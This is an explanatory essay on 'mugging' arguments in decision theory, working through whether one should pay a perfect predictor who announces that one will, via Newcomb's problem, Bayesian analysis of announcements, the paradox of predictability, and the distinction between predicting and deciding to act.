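# Should you pay because a predictor says you will? Mugging arguments in decision theory

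## The stranger who predicts that you will pay

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Several of its best-known puzzles involve a predictor, an imagined being that forecasts people's choices with very high or perfect accuracy and does not lie. Writers on online forums usually call it Omega, while academic papers mostly call it the predictor. In some of these puzzles, the predictor or another stranger with unusual powers wants money from you, and your own principles appear to imply that you must pay.

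In the simplest case, Omega appears in front of you and says it has predicted that you will give it $5. In this version Omega is never wrong. It is also honest and bears you neither goodwill nor malice. It offers no reward, makes no threat and gives no explanation. You have to decide whether to pay.

A contributor to an online forum posed this question in February 2010. He had been following a debate about counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor called Omega asks you for money because of what it would have done had a coin landed the other way. The answer seemed obvious to him, and he was annoyed that others didn't find it obvious too. He reduced the puzzle to a predictor, a prediction and five dollars, hoping to expose what he took to be the basic confusion about Omega.

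His own answer was that you will pay, because Omega would not have made the prediction if you were going to refuse. If Omega did make it and you kept your money, then Omega was wrongly described as a perfect predictor.

He expected some readers to object that nobody gives a stranger $5 for nothing, so Omega could never truthfully predict that you will. He replied that Omega needs only one situation in which you would have a good reason to pay, and it will appear in that one. Perhaps it gives you a long argument, or $10 in return. He thought the question could leave out the reason because Omega has already taken it into account in its prediction, along with any complaints you make before paying. He acknowledged that, on this reading, his claim is close to a tautology (if you have a good reason to give Omega $5, you will).

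That answer is about what will happen. Others in the discussion then considered what you should do, and two arguments for paying emerged.

### Two arguments for paying

One participant remarked that if Omega is perfect, you may as well hand over the money straight away. With its steps written out, this is the consistency argument:

1. The predictor is never wrong and does not lie.
2. It says that you will give it $5.
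3. So you will give it $5.
4. If you are certain to do something, you should go ahead and do it.
5. So you should give it $5.

Lines 1 to 3 restate the original answer. Line 4 is the step from a fact about your future to advice, and the remark about "may as well" leaves that step implicit.

Another participant said the case felt to him just like being mugged. He knew that he would end up paying, and he did not want the payment to come about through some process he could not foresee and might not recover from. His examples were an epileptic seizure and a lightning strike. So he would hand over the cash at once. This is the pay-now argument:

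1. You will give the predictor $5 sooner or later.
2. If you do not hand it over willingly now, some later event will bring the payment about.
3. You cannot foresee that event, and it may do you lasting harm.
4. Paying now costs the same $5 and spares you the harm.
5. So you should pay now.

Its author added a deadline to make the case more vivid. Suppose Omega says that you will pay within one minute, and you are determined not to. He argued that you should grow more worried as the seconds go by, because you are still going to pay and there is less time left for something to change your mind gently. Omega need not be the one who hurts you. It may have come to you because it foresaw a brain injury that would have happened anyway. He also held that the reasoning works no matter how accurate the predictor is.

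Unlike the consistency argument, which doesn't involve costs, the pay-now argument is based entirely on them. The argument is that you should choose the less dangerous of two ways to lose $5, which makes it look much more like ordinary prudence.

A street mugger gets your wallet by making it dangerous to refuse, whereas any pressure you feel to pay Omega comes from your own reasoning. Someone argues that principles you accept about belief and choice require you to give something up to a party who has shown no ordinary claim to it, which is why people call such cases muggings. The name also covers Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger asks for five dollars and offers to save a googolplex of lives, a number with more digits than anyone could write down.

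### Newcomb's problem

We need three terms to say exactly how a prediction affects a choice. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not. The conditional probability of X given Y, written Pr(X | Y), is the probability of X supposing that Y is true. When Pr(Y) is above zero, Pr(X | Y) equals the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of Y.

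To calculate the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it would be) by its probability, then add up the results. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as the traditional method for evaluating an agent's options. The main rival theories all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

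Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, is the standard illustration of the disagreement. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is inside.

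*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) adds that the accuracy has to hold separately for people who take one box and people who take two. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 people in every 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" will be right 99% of the time but wrong about everyone who takes one.

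Suppose that 1,000 people have played before you, that 500 took only the opaque box and 500 took both, and that the predictor was correct for 99% of each group. Then 495 of those who took one box found the million, as did 5 of those who took both. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore 0.99 conditional on taking one box and 0.01 conditional on taking both. If we don't condition on the choice, it is 500 out of 1,000, or 0.5.

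Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. It uses the conditional probabilities. Treating dollars as utility, the sums are:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT takes one box because its expected value is far higher. This would be true even if the predictor were much less accurate. If its accuracy is R, taking one box has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal calculates that taking one box is better whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

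Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Your choice has no effect on a box that the predictor filled before you chose, so the probability that the box is full must be the same for both options. If your credence that it is full is 0.5, in line with the record, the sums are:

- Opaque box only: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

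A follower of CDT takes both boxes because, whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both leaves you $1,000 better off than leaving the transparent box behind. Any credence other than 0.5 would give the same gap, so neither that figure nor the 99% accuracy affects the choice.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, bring the difference down to a single term. They divide the facts about the world into those your act can influence, C, and those it cannot, K. If A is the act and u measures how good the outcome is, the two theories calculate:

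- EDT: Σ<sub>K</sub> Pr(K | A) Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)
- CDT: Σ<sub>K</sub> Pr(K) Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

In Newcomb's problem, K is the state of the opaque box. EDT counts your act as evidence about that state, while CDT does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise explains that the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option you take, and that causal decision theorists interpret this dependence as causal, not merely evidential.

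People who take one box tend to go home with a million dollars and people who take both with a thousand, which defenders of one-boxing consider a strong argument for their view. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a one-boxer whose million was already in the box would have got another $1,000 by taking both.

The smoking lesion problem involves no predictor, and it counts against EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smoking and cancer are correlated even though smoking does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows the simple form of EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although refusing does not protect its health. An agent who follows CDT smokes. More elaborate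 versions of EDT can avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents who follow those versions also take both of Newcomb's boxes.

David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, accused EDT of "managing the news", or arranging to receive good evidence when the facts are already settled. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem does not prove it, since other theories recommend one box for reasons unrelated to news. Neal counts fifty-seven years of argument without a consensus, and favours taking both boxes whenever the predictor uses methods that could exist today. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, blames the lack of consensus partly on writers who use different notations and often claim that one theory performs better than another without defining good performance.

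Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), in which you choose the output of your decision procedure instead of a single physical act. An accurate predictor works from a model of that same procedure, so an agent who follows FDT treats the prediction as depending on the choice and takes one box. In updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative, you choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation you might face. You judge the policy from the standpoint you had before you learned which situation you were in.

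Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem requires that participants not know what the predictor forecast about them, though they may know the rules, the predictor's accuracy and something of its methods. He applies this condition to a game-show story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Neal concludes that she does not face Newcomb's problem. The stranger who wants $5 tells you the prediction before you act, so you don't even have to work it out.

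## What the prediction tells you, and when it can be true

We can call Omega's statement a bare announcement because it comes with no reason to pay. It is still evidence about what you will do, and the strength of that evidence depends more on which people Omega chooses to talk to than on how clever Omega is.

### The arithmetic of being told

Let A stand for "you pay" and O for "Omega announces that you will pay". Your credence in A after hearing the announcement should be the conditional probability Pr(A | O). Its numerator, the probability of A and O together, is Pr(O | A) × Pr(A). Its denominator, the probability of O, has two parts to add up, because you can hear the announcement either as someone who pays or as someone who doesn't. The result is Bayes' theorem:

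Pr(A | O) = Pr(O | A) Pr(A) / [Pr(O | A) Pr(A) + Pr(O | not-A) Pr(not-A)]

(Some philosophers deny that you can hold a credence about an act while you are still deciding whether to do it. A later section covers that dispute.)

Suppose Omega never tells anyone who is going to refuse that they will pay. Then Pr(O | not-A) is 0, so the last term disappears and the numerator and denominator are equal. Your credence that you will pay should therefore be 1, however unlikely you thought it beforehand, as long as you hadn't ruled it out altogether.

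The calculation assumes only that Omega avoids people who would refuse, not that it influences your choice. A participant in the forum discussion worked through the same formula and concluded that a perfect Omega will ask less often, but won't cause anyone to pay more often. Similarly, a tailor who calls only on people over six feet tall will have only tall customers, without having made anyone taller.

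Suppose Omega sometimes makes mistakes, and 1% of the 10,000 people in a town would pay $5 if Omega told them they will. Omega tells all 100 of them and, by mistake, 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. So 199 people hear that they will pay, and 100 of them do. If you are one of the 199 and know nothing that sets you apart from the others, your credence that you will pay should be 100/199, or just over 50%.

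This Omega misjudges 99 people out of 10,000, so it judges about 99% of the town correctly. But when it announces that someone will pay, it is wrong about half the time, because the 1% of refusers it misjudges are nearly as numerous as all the payers. If half the town would pay, the same error rate would mean that 5,000 payers and 50 refusers heard the announcement, and it would come true for 99% of them. If only one person would pay, it would come true for about 1%.

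Nobody has measured how many people would pay. One participant thought people would give him nothing if he went up to them, said he was good at predicting them and told them they would give him $5. Another said he would probably pay if Omega materialised out of thin air, just to stay on its good side.

### The determined refuser

Perhaps you know the record of the announcements themselves. Omega has told 10,000 people that they will pay, and 9,900 of them did. It is tempting to conclude that your own chance of paying is 99%. But you also know that you are determined to refuse, and most of those 10,000 people may have been nothing like you. Suppose they divide as follows:

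| State of mind on hearing the announcement | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to refuse | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,890 | 10 | 9,900 |
| All hearers | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Of the 100 people who were determined to refuse, 10 paid. If you are as determined as they were, your credence that you will pay should be 10%; for everyone else, it should be 99.9%. Omega's overall accuracy is a poor guide to your own case because most of its errors are about the small group you belong to. Neal guards against relying on overall accuracy in Newcomb's problem by requiring the predictor to be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately.

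So the predictor's accuracy matters to the pay-now argument, contrary to its author's claim. For the determined refuser in the table, the argument's first line has only a 10% chance of being true.

One forum participant took the point much further. He estimated that even if Omega were wrong only once in a million times, he would have only about an even chance of paying when he didn't want to. He reasoned that nearly all of Omega's errors would involve people who meant to refuse, while almost none of its successes would. In a million announcements with one error, the person who didn't pay was almost certainly determined to refuse. The odds are even if about one of the 999,999 who paid had been just as determined. He called this a crude estimate, and small changes in the number of determined refusers who pay shift it a lot. If 99 had paid instead of one, a determined refuser's chance of paying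 would be 99%.

When Omega is perfect, your determination to refuse makes no difference to the calculation, because there are no errors for your determination to explain. Even people determined to refuse must have paid if they heard the announcement. An Omega that is wrong once in a million times may therefore be a very poor approximation of a perfect one. For your purposes, it comes close only if it is also extremely accurate about people as determined as you are.

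How much a prediction tells you depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. The forum post *Is Omega Impossible?* questions whether Newcomb's problem can be set up without contradiction, and commenters replied that the predictor need not be perfect. One added that a predictor might beat chance by asking people what they will do and believing them, in which case the best plan is to lie and take both boxes. Another suggested asking whether the predictor's model of you is similar enough to you to make the same decision. If Omega judged you by how generous your neighbours are, you know how determined you are to refuse and it doesn't. If it modelled your determination as well, you should expect to pay.

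### Four ways of responding to an announcement

So far we have assumed that Omega can announce its prediction without making it false, but hearing a prediction can change what you do. A stable prediction is one that remains true after the agent hears it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a simple way to find one. If P is the prediction and f(P) is what the agent does after hearing it, the announcement is true only if P = f(P).

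Omega could say "you will pay" or "you will refuse", and you could respond to each by paying or by refusing. That allows exactly four functions, and so four types of agent:

| Type | If told "you will pay" | If told "you will refuse" | Stable announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady payer | Pays | Pays | "You will pay" |
| Steady refuser | Refuses | Refuses | "You will refuse" |
| Complier | Pays | Refuses | Both |
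| Contrarian | Refuses | Pays | Neither |

A steady payer hands over the $5 for his own reasons, perhaps because he gives money to anyone who stops him in the street. Omega describes him correctly, but he would have paid anyway. Rummens and Cuypers give a similar example, in which someone predicts that tomorrow you will help your neighbour fix a shed, and you see no good reason not to. They find it implausible that you are any less free just because the prediction fits your character and your reasons.

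The complier, whom Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist, is the only type who pays because of the announcement. If Omega had told him "you will refuse", he would have refused because of that. Since he would make either announcement true, Omega can choose which one to make and still be accurate and honest.

Anyone who follows the consistency argument is a complier, someone who does what he is certain to do because he is certain to do it. If Omega had told him that he would refuse, the same argument would have led him to refuse.

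A perfect and honest Omega can say "you will pay" only to steady payers and compliers. If you have no reason of your own to pay and you don't do things merely because someone has predicted them, you will not hear this prediction. The later discussion of blackmail covers what this means for someone choosing a policy in advance.

When the person who posed the original question tried to write the forecast out in full, he noticed that it had to refer to itself, because it was a forecast of what you would do on hearing that same forecast. He wondered whether this would cause trouble for the mathematics. Another participant replied that it need not, and pointed to quines, which are computer programs that print their own source code. A text can contain a complete description of itself without contradiction. The only difficulty is whether P = f(P) has a solution, and it does for three of the four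 types.

Rummens and Cuypers call the complier's case exceptional and expect equations of this form to have no solution in general. That seems too strong for a single choice between two acts, where one of the two types whose behaviour depends on the announcement gives two solutions and the other gives none. Their pessimism makes more sense for longer forecasts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a book containing the full and correct story of his life, which stays correct even after he reads it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist, but they think it would be a fluke, because every passage the reader might react to would have to stay true once he had read it. A bare announcement is like a single line from the book, and Omega doesn't need luck to get it right, since it can look for a reader of whom the line is true.

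### The contrarian

It is easy to build a contrarian, a device that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. A computer that prints 1 when you type 0, and 0 when you type 1, is a contrarian if you type a forecast of what it will print. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device that receives a forecast of whether it will turn on its red light or its green light, then turns on the other. He sets it against a Laplacean intelligence, a being that knows the laws of a deterministic universe and its complete state at some moment, and can calculate without limit. It is hard to see how either could fail, but one must if the intelligence has to give the device its forecast. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Ismael discusses the same encounter in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

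A person could apparently do what the device does. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael supposes that someone with full knowledge of the laws and initial conditions tells you what you will choose. She expects most of us to think that you could make it your policy to do the opposite, and that nothing would stop you from carrying it out.

More knowledge does not help the predictor. In Rummens and Cuypers's version, it has to write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and the contrarian then reads the number and chooses the other one. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. It can work out beforehand that it will write 0 and the contrarian will choose 1, but it can't fix the prediction by writing 1, because the contrarian would then choose 0. Faster calculation doesn't help either, since the contrarian only has to read the number and has time to do so.

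An observer outside the universe could correctly predict that the predictor will write 0 and the contrarian will choose 1, because nobody inside the universe could learn of this forecast and react to it. Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that contrarian behaviour shows that human beings are essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers answer that everything in the case is determined, but the predictor cannot announce a correct prediction because the contrarian will do the opposite of whatever it announces.

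The paradox's implications are still disputed. Dorst uses it to defend the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that happens, and do not drive events forward. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) holds that it has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. The case of the stranger and the $5 needs only the paradox's logical core. As Dorst points out, the impossible situation arises only if the predictor makes its forecast, the device receives it, and the device works properly. If any one of these conditions fails, the predictor and the device can exist in the same universe.

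In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) builds a more general argument on the same conflict. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One subject, Bob, rebels if he sees a forecast that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the forecast is below 50%, he does. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its forecast. Then the researchers use it to predict what he will do after they show him the forecast.

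Askell lists three assumptions that cannot all hold:

- Prediction: some process always produces an accurate forecast of the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: some process, given a forecast of its own behaviour, always behaves differently.
- Co-implementation: the rebellious process successfully runs on the forecast.

Other puzzles about self-reference lead people to give up different assumptions. Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, so the counterpart of Prediction fails there. When the puzzle is whether you could go back in time and kill your own grandfather, most people reject the counterpart of Rebellion and say that you can't. For Bob, Askell leans towards giving up Prediction. If agents are free to choose and can follow a rule like Bob's, even full information about them will not always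 let us predict them, even though their choices aren't random. Askell doesn't find this very worrying, because the failures occur where the forecast influences the act.

Bob's rule is also unusually abrupt. If a person's chance of acting changed smoothly with the probability in the forecast, at least one forecast would be correct. For example, a forecast of 50% is correct for someone who acts with probability 1 − p after hearing the figure p. No forecast is correct for Bob because his behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other at exactly 50%.

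Askell finds it unsatisfying to deny Co-implementation, because we would have to suppose that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense every time the researchers try to show Bob its output. But the researchers decide whether Bob sees a forecast, whereas Omega decides for itself whether to speak, and it can stay silent whenever it meets a contrarian. So contrarians rule out a perfect and honest predictor that has to announce its forecast to everyone, but not one that can choose whom to tell "you will pay".

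### Must Omega lie to a simulation?

Another participant thought he had found a contradiction in Omega's honesty. Suppose Omega predicts by running perfect simulations. To find out what you will do after hearing "I have predicted that you will pay", it has to simulate you hearing those words before it has made any prediction. The simulated Omega is therefore lying when it says it has made one.

The easiest reply is that Omega doesn't need simulations. You can be confident that a friend would accept a free million dollars without simulating them, and that a pan of water will boil on the stove without tracking every molecule. The scenario requires only that Omega's forecasts are right.

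The person who asked the original question gave a different reply. Suppose that on Wednesday you plan tomorrow's conversation and think, "I will say that today is Thursday". You have not lied, because the words refer to the day on which you will say them. Likewise, the simulated Omega's words refer to the later moment when the forecast exists.

That deals with the timing, but some simulated people will refuse. If Omega tells a simulated person "you will pay" and that person refuses, Omega has told them a falsehood, whatever the tense. Participants who raised this problem saw two ways to preserve Omega's honesty. They could say that the simulated Omega lied and the real one did not, or that lying to a simulation doesn't count, which they expected to be unpopular if the simulated person is conscious. One participant preferred to weaken the assumption to say only that Omega does not lie to you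 during the experiment, and concluded that "Omega never lies" is harder to state precisely than it seems.

If Omega does use conscious simulations, they also affect how confident you should be that you will pay. In the earlier example of a town where 100 out of 10,000 people would pay, Omega simulates all 10,000 hearing the announcement, finds the 100 who pay, and makes the real announcement only to them. That makes 10,100 hearers, simulated and real, of whom only 200 pay. If you could be any one of them and cannot tell which, your credence that you are about to pay should be roughly 2%, even though Omega's real announcements are never wrong. Your credence should be 1 only if you are sure that you are not in one of the simulations.

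### Is there anything left to decide?

Some readers accept that Omega is possible but think it makes no sense to ask what you should do. One of them argued from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the prediction that you will pay is correct, you cannot falsify it by refusing, so it is pointless to ask whether you should refuse. On this reader's view, anyone who is in the scenario will pay.

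This objection doesn't support paying, because if there is no fact about what you should do, then "you should give it $5" isn't true either.

It also relies on a doubtful use of "cannot". Omega's forecast is correct if you pay, even if you were able to refuse. Nobody is forcing the steady payer to pay. If he had been going to refuse, Omega would have made no forecast, so his refusal would not have made a true forecast false. The same reasoning would apply to every true statement about the future. If it is true that you will have toast tomorrow, it would follow that you cannot have anything else, and that nobody could sensibly advise you to try porridge. Another participant put the reply more briefly, saying that a forecast of what an agent would do may differ from advice about what she should do.

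Some of the puzzlement comes from the way people ask the question. "What do you do?" normally follows a description that includes all the relevant facts, so readers picture an ordinary day on which a stranger tells them they will give him $5, and they imagine walking away. But if Omega is right, the description omits some fact that will lead them to pay. Perhaps somebody has drugged their drink. The participant who made this point thought that readers answer a different question from the one asked.

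A harder version of the objection is that comparing paying with refusing requires you to consider a case where Omega says "you will pay" and you refuse, and no such case exists when Omega is perfect. Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* addresses this difficulty using a puzzle called Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. In Leong's version, you lose 50 if you pay and 1,000,000 if you stay in the desert. Once you are in town, you no longer need the driver, so you may be tempted not to pay.

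A driver who predicts perfectly would not have picked up an agent who never pays, so asking whether it is rational for that agent not to pay in town assumes a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so you could prove both that the agent pays in town and that it doesn't.

Leong considers letting the driver make a very rare mistake. The driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and if it is 1, he takes you to town whatever he predicts. An agent who never pays would then occasionally reach town, and we could ask what it does there. But the answer may not apply to a perfect driver, since an agent might reasonably act differently with a perfect driver than with a nearly perfect one. The driver could instead predict whether it is coherent to place you in town. Leong finds it unclear what this means, since all contradictory situations seem to be the same.

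His own proposal is to ask how the agent responds to an impossible input, which does not require an impossible situation. It works in four steps:

1. List the possible worlds in the problem, leaving the agent's way of deciding blank. Here there are three: waiting in the desert, having arrived in town, and still being in the desert after the driver has gone.
2. Give each world a number.
3. Fix a procedure that takes everything the agent has observed, including the rules of the problem, and returns the number of the matching world.
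4. Let the agent's decision procedure take that number and return an act.

A procedure that never pays returns "don't pay" when given the number for the town. An agent that follows it never reaches the town, but the number is only an input and contains no contradiction. The driver can therefore work out what the agent would do, and is a perfect predictor if the forecast always matches the procedure's output. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already does something very similar, since its policies cover even observations that the agent could never make without contradiction.

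The table of four types depends on this idea. It lists the steady refuser as refusing if told "you will pay", although a perfect and honest Omega would never tell him that. On Leong's account, the entry describes how he would respond to those words as an input, and Omega doesn't say them to him because he would refuse.

Another forum proposal keeps the impossible situation but ranks claims about it by the length of their proofs. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd and we want to know what an agent would do if it were even. If "an even digit implies that the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "an even digit implies that the agent refuses", Omega should conclude that the agent would pay. This method gives an answer, but the answer could change with the proof system.

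Leong also asks which situations an announced prediction applies to. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* starts from a betting problem described by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins you 1 or loses you 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins you 2 or loses you 1. Before you choose, an infallible oracle tells you whether you will win your bet.

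If the prediction is that you will win, the Red Sox seem the better bet because they pay 2 instead of 1. They also seem better if the prediction is that you will lose, because you lose 1 instead of 2. So you always bet on the Red Sox and lose 90% of the time. On average you lose 0.7 per game, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 0.7.

Leong thinks the mistake is to assume the oracle would have said the same thing if you were going to choose differently. Suppose the Yankees are going to win. If you would bet on them after hearing "you will win", the oracle can truthfully say it. If you would bet on the Red Sox after hearing it, the statement would be false, so the oracle would not say it. If you would also bet on the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", that statement would be false too, and the oracle has to stay silent.

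Commenters disagreed about whether this settles the matter. One said that if "you will win" leads you to lose, the speaker was never an oracle, so you don't need to restrict its words to particular worlds. Another objected that, while you are still choosing, you don't know which option you will take. If you don't know where the forecast stops being reliable, you can't use it to compare your options. He suggested assuming that the forecast is correct under every option you consider, just as we already assume that you could choose any of them.

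That assumption works for the bet, since you could win with either team. It fails for a bare announcement, because you cannot suppose both that "you will pay" is correct and that you refuse. Paying would be the only option left, with nothing to compare it to.

In an example from the same discussion, an oracle tells you that your taxi will arrive in one minute. You can use this information, because the taxi is coming whether or not you pick up your coat. If the oracle instead tells you that you will pick up your coat in time for the taxi, you learn what you will choose, but nothing about what would happen if you left the coat behind. Omega's announcement about the $5 is like the prediction about the coat.

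## Expecting to pay and having a reason to pay

The fourth line of the consistency argument says that if you are certain to do something, you should do it. This is how the argument gets from "you will give it $5" to "you should give it $5". A participant in the 2010 discussion rejected this step. Someone else had written that if a perfect predictor told him he would pay, he would end up handing over the $5 for some reason or other. The participant agreed that you should expect this, but denied that it gives you a reason to pay if you otherwise wouldn't. Omega's announcement is a reason to expect that compelling reasons to pay will turn up, but if they don't, you have no reason to act as if they had.

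Another participant jokingly predicted that a mugger would soon pull a gun and make him choose between his life and giving $5 to the mugger's friend Omega. The gun would give him a compelling reason to pay, and that reason would be just as good if Omega had said nothing.

The reply needs correcting because you might pay even if no good reason turns up, for example because you get scared or misunderstand what is going on. So the announcement should lead you to expect some explanation for your paying, but not necessarily a good reason to pay.

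Line 4 also goes wrong in cases that don't involve Omega. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), imagines a friend who has just come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. You tell him it would be better to save it or repair his house. He agrees, but says he was only predicting what he will do. He may have good evidence for his prediction, but none of it makes gambling a good idea. Yet if he became certain that he would gamble, line 4 would imply that he should.

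### Two ways to answer "why?"

The friend says "I'm going to gamble it away" as a forecast, but someone else could use the same words to announce a plan. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by the justification the speaker would give, if any. She did not think it was enough to say that we can tell them apart intuitively, and she thought it useless to look inward for the difference. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* illustrates her distinction with "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has done no work can support that statement with evidence. A student who means to fail would instead mention what makes failing attractive, such as getting out of a course his parents chose for him.

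In Anscombe's words, the second kind of reason suggests "what it would be good to make happen with a view to an objective". Her test is whether a certain sense of "why?" applies to the statement. Suppose you say you are going to give Omega $5, and a friend asks why. If you answer that Omega says so and is never wrong, you have explained how you know you will pay, but not what good you see in paying.

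In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home without any, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's list includes butter that the man never bought, the mistake is in the detective's list, and the man has no reason to go back for the butter. Omega's forecast is like a detective's list written in advance, but the consistency argument treats it as though it were your own shopping list. If you kept your $5, the forecast would be wrong, but you would not have done anything wrong.

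Hampshire (1967), in *Freedom of Mind*, explains what makes something your reason for acting. If you are doing something because it will help your friend, you would become less sure about doing it, at least for a time, if you learned that it wouldn't help. You can usually know this without studying your past behaviour, although such a study might show that you were deceiving yourself. By this test, Omega's announcement can be someone's reason for paying, because a complier would reconsider if he found out that Omega had predicted nothing. But the test shows only what moves him, and his reason may still be a bad one.

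Hampshire also says that when you deliberate, becoming sure that you will do something amounts to deciding to do it. He is describing someone who becomes sure by considering reasons for the act. Omega's announcement can make you sure that you will pay before you have considered any reasons, so Hampshire's claim helps the consistency argument less than it may seem to.

Hampshire also discusses a man who holds a belief because a hypnotist suggested it. Once the man learns this, he has to ask whether the hypnotist's suggestions are a reliable guide to the truth, and until he finds out, he is only inclined to believe. Hampshire thinks it remains up to you to decide your aims, like your beliefs, by argument, however much you learn about their causes. So if you notice that Omega's words are making you inclined to pay, you can stop and ask whether they are a reason to pay. The encyclopedia entry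 *Hampshire, Stuart Newton (1914–2004)* says he held that people can always "stand back" from a prediction of what they will do, and that this changes the situation. A perfect Omega would have to take that into account before it spoke.

### Whether you will and whether to

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) develops the distinction through a player who is going to lose a match. She might predict this because her opponent is better, or she might decide to throw the match because of something she sees as a reason to lose, such as a bribe. She believes she will lose in both cases, but she reaches that belief by answering a different question in each.

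Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether a player will lose from the question of whether to lose by the reasons that bear on them, not merely by their grammar. Anyone can ask whether a player will lose. Evidence bears on that question, and settling it produces a belief. The player can ask whether to lose only about herself, and she forms an intention when she settles it. The reasons that bear on this second question are practical reasons, which are considerations for or against doing something.

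Omega's announcement is excellent evidence about whether you will pay, but it doesn't by itself give you a reason to pay, because it doesn't link paying to any benefit, such as gaining a reward or avoiding a threat.

Hieronymi uses an extreme case to test how different the two questions are. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go.

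The neuroscientists could move your legs for you, but if they want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you can predict that decision without having made it. When you decide, you will think of something in favour of a walk, perhaps that it is a sunny day, rather than appeal to the evidence about the chip. In the same way, if you pay Omega intentionally, you will have to decide to pay at some point, even if you were told beforehand that you would.

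On Hieronymi's view, you can still use predictions when you decide. Her player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. The prediction is then part of her reasoning, but only because she can gain something by acting on it. The pay-now argument, which a later section examines, depends on a gain of this kind.

### Certain and impervious

Line 4 sounds plausible partly because it resembles good advice. If you can't do anything about something, you should plan around it instead of trying to decide whether it will happen. Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude and thinks it is the right one to take towards your eventual death. She argues that it is right because death is impervious to your decisions, meaning that it will come whatever you decide, and not because death is certain.

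To separate the two, she describes a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, where nothing you do affects the chance. You are uncertain what will happen, but there is still no point in trying to decide it. Her opposite case is a job offer that you are certain you will accept, because you know what you care about and what you find convincing. It would be absurd to sit back and wait for the acceptance to happen. You are certain of it partly because you are certain of your decision, so you still have to decide. Adding an ordinary open choice gives four cases:

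| | Impervious to your decision | Depends on your decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | You will die one day | You will accept a job you know you want |
| Uncertain | The genetic condition may become fatal | You may or may not go out this evening |

If Omega is perfect and you will pay by choice, your payment belongs in the same cell as the job. It is certain, and it will happen because you decide to make it. The consistency argument recommends the attitude that suits the left-hand column. (If the money were going to leave your pocket whatever you decided, the payment would be impervious, but then there would be no question about whether to pay.)

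Accepting the job is one of Hieronymi's "happy cases", where your reasons strongly favour the very act you expect to perform. Paying Omega $5 for nothing is what she calls an unhappy case, because you have evidence that you will pay but practical reasons not to.

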